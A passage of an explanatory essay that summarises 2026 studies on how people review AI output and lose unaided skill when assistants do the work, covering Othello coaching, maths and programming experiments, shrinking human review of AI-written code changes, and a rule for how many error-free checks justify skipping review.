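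People can also notice different problems than AI does. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Criticisms overlapped by 5.1% between a human and an AI reviewer, 3.4% between two humans, and 20.9% between two AI reviewers. A person added to a panel of AI reviewers is therefore likely to raise more new criticisms than another AI would. Shi and colleagues similarly found that Sonnet and a Gemini model shared more mistakes with each other than either did with people.

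### Playing on without the assistant

Reviewing is a skill that people may not build if an assistant does their practice for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that lacking this skill matters most where the tool is weakest or absent. A high score with the assistant doesn't show whether the person has learned anything.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues tested how well people played the board game Othello on their own after working with an AI assistant. In one group, 111 people played the end of a game with GPT-5.5 as a coach, then played the end of two similar games without it. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so bad advice was not a problem. Players had to send the assistant at least five messages.

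Among the 97 people who finished all three games, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307). That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, but it means that the assisted score was a poor guide to what people could do alone. The kinds of message they sent help explain why:

| Share of a player's messages | Correlation with result, with assistant | Correlation with later results, without it |
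| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking aloud ("I'm considering this square because...") | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

One player's messages were "Where?!" and then "now?" four times. This player won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs and averaged 24 in the next two games. Another player claimed that White couldn't take a certain corner, and the assistant pointed out a diagonal line that the player had overlooked. The assistant could correct this mistake only because the player had stated it. That player averaged 36 discs in later games.

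The assistant's replies followed the same pattern. Players did better later when it had described the position more often (+0.23) and worse when it had named the best move more often (−0.24). Li and colleagues also rewrote real messages and resent them to the assistant. Turning a message into a direct request for a move made the assistant more likely to give one, while turning it into a question about the previous move made the assistant describe the board more. Users can therefore influence the kind of help they get, but this doesn't show that they learn more as a result.

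On average, using the assistant neither helped nor harmed later play. In the last two games, the assisted group held only 0.25 more discs per game than another 100 people who played all three games without AI, a difference that could be chance. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.8 more discs than the group without AI, but that compares a selected part of one group with the whole of another. People who think aloud may pay more attention to the board, and the researchers' few measures of earlier skill were too weak to rule this out.

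### After researchers take the AI away

To find out whether access to AI itself causes people to do worse later, researchers have to assign it at random. In April 2026, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reported three such experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had GPT-5 beside a series of problems and could get the answer just by asking for it. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, which the researchers used as a measure of persistence. These are the results for the last three problems:

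| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could easily pass that test. Exclusions, including failed attention checks, removed 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The difference in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The reading experiment also had a pretest, and both differences were clear.

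In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who had never had AI. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may have affected the results, but these groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

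These experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after they lost the AI, so they don't show a lasting loss of ability. Some participants may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI, especially since they earned nothing extra for right answers. Part of the difference may also just be practice that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also make unaided work feel slower and harder than before, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

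Longer-term evidence comes from mathematics courses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on inside the learning software. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly in supervised tests fell by 25%, also relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would then have about a 64% chance.

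The fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers couldn't see who had used AI. But the fall fits an earlier experiment that Rismanchian and colleagues cite, in which access to GPT-4 raised students' scores in mathematics practice by 48% and lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Programmers need skill to check AI-written code, and they may be using AI while they acquire that skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half scored about 4 points lower than the other half. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

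The assistant didn't clearly save time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their messages. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns of use:

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
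| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code sent between 5 and 15 messages, took the longest and scored lowest. Their messages were mostly about getting the program to work, while the higher-scoring groups asked how it worked. The exact scores mean little because the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach.

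Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require fewer messages and so give people less reason to think about the task.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

An agent can take many steps before anyone sees a result. Suppose the tenant asks one to arrange the whole move. It assumes thirty days' notice, writes the letter, books a van for the 31st and cancels the electricity. In a chat, the tenant could have questioned the notice period after the first reply. With the agent, three other decisions already depend on that assumption, and the tenant has to find the mistake in a finished plan.

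Software companies already face this problem on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they are added. By April 2026, the monthly number per active developer had risen from 21 to 44. AI wrote about 90% of them, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

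The company's total number of changes rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from 19% to 84%. If the shares and the totals cover the same period, every 100 changes at the start became 310 by the end:

| | Before | After |
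| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Someone may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the middle row doesn't show how much people checked.

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews had rarely caught much. If AI reviewers tend to miss the same things as the AI that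 wrote the code, some errors may take longer to find.

Reviewers who are short of time need a good estimate of how often the agent is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in simulated reviews of briefs for a client. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% instead of the true 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure got through. Relying on the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added an average of 135 minutes of later work, assuming 600 minutes per error.

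The paper also gives a rule for when a good record justifies skipping review. If skipping is acceptable below an error rate of *q*, reviewers should first see about

3 ÷ *q*

checks in a row without an error, all on the same kind of task. If the true error rate were *q*, a clean run that long would happen only about 5% of the time. In the earlier example with a $40 loss, checking stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 7.5%, which calls for 40 clean checks, or 80 if each check catches only half of the errors. A company can collect that many in a week. For the lease, where the threshold was about one error in 200 letters, it would take around 600 clean checks, so the tenant should just read the lease.
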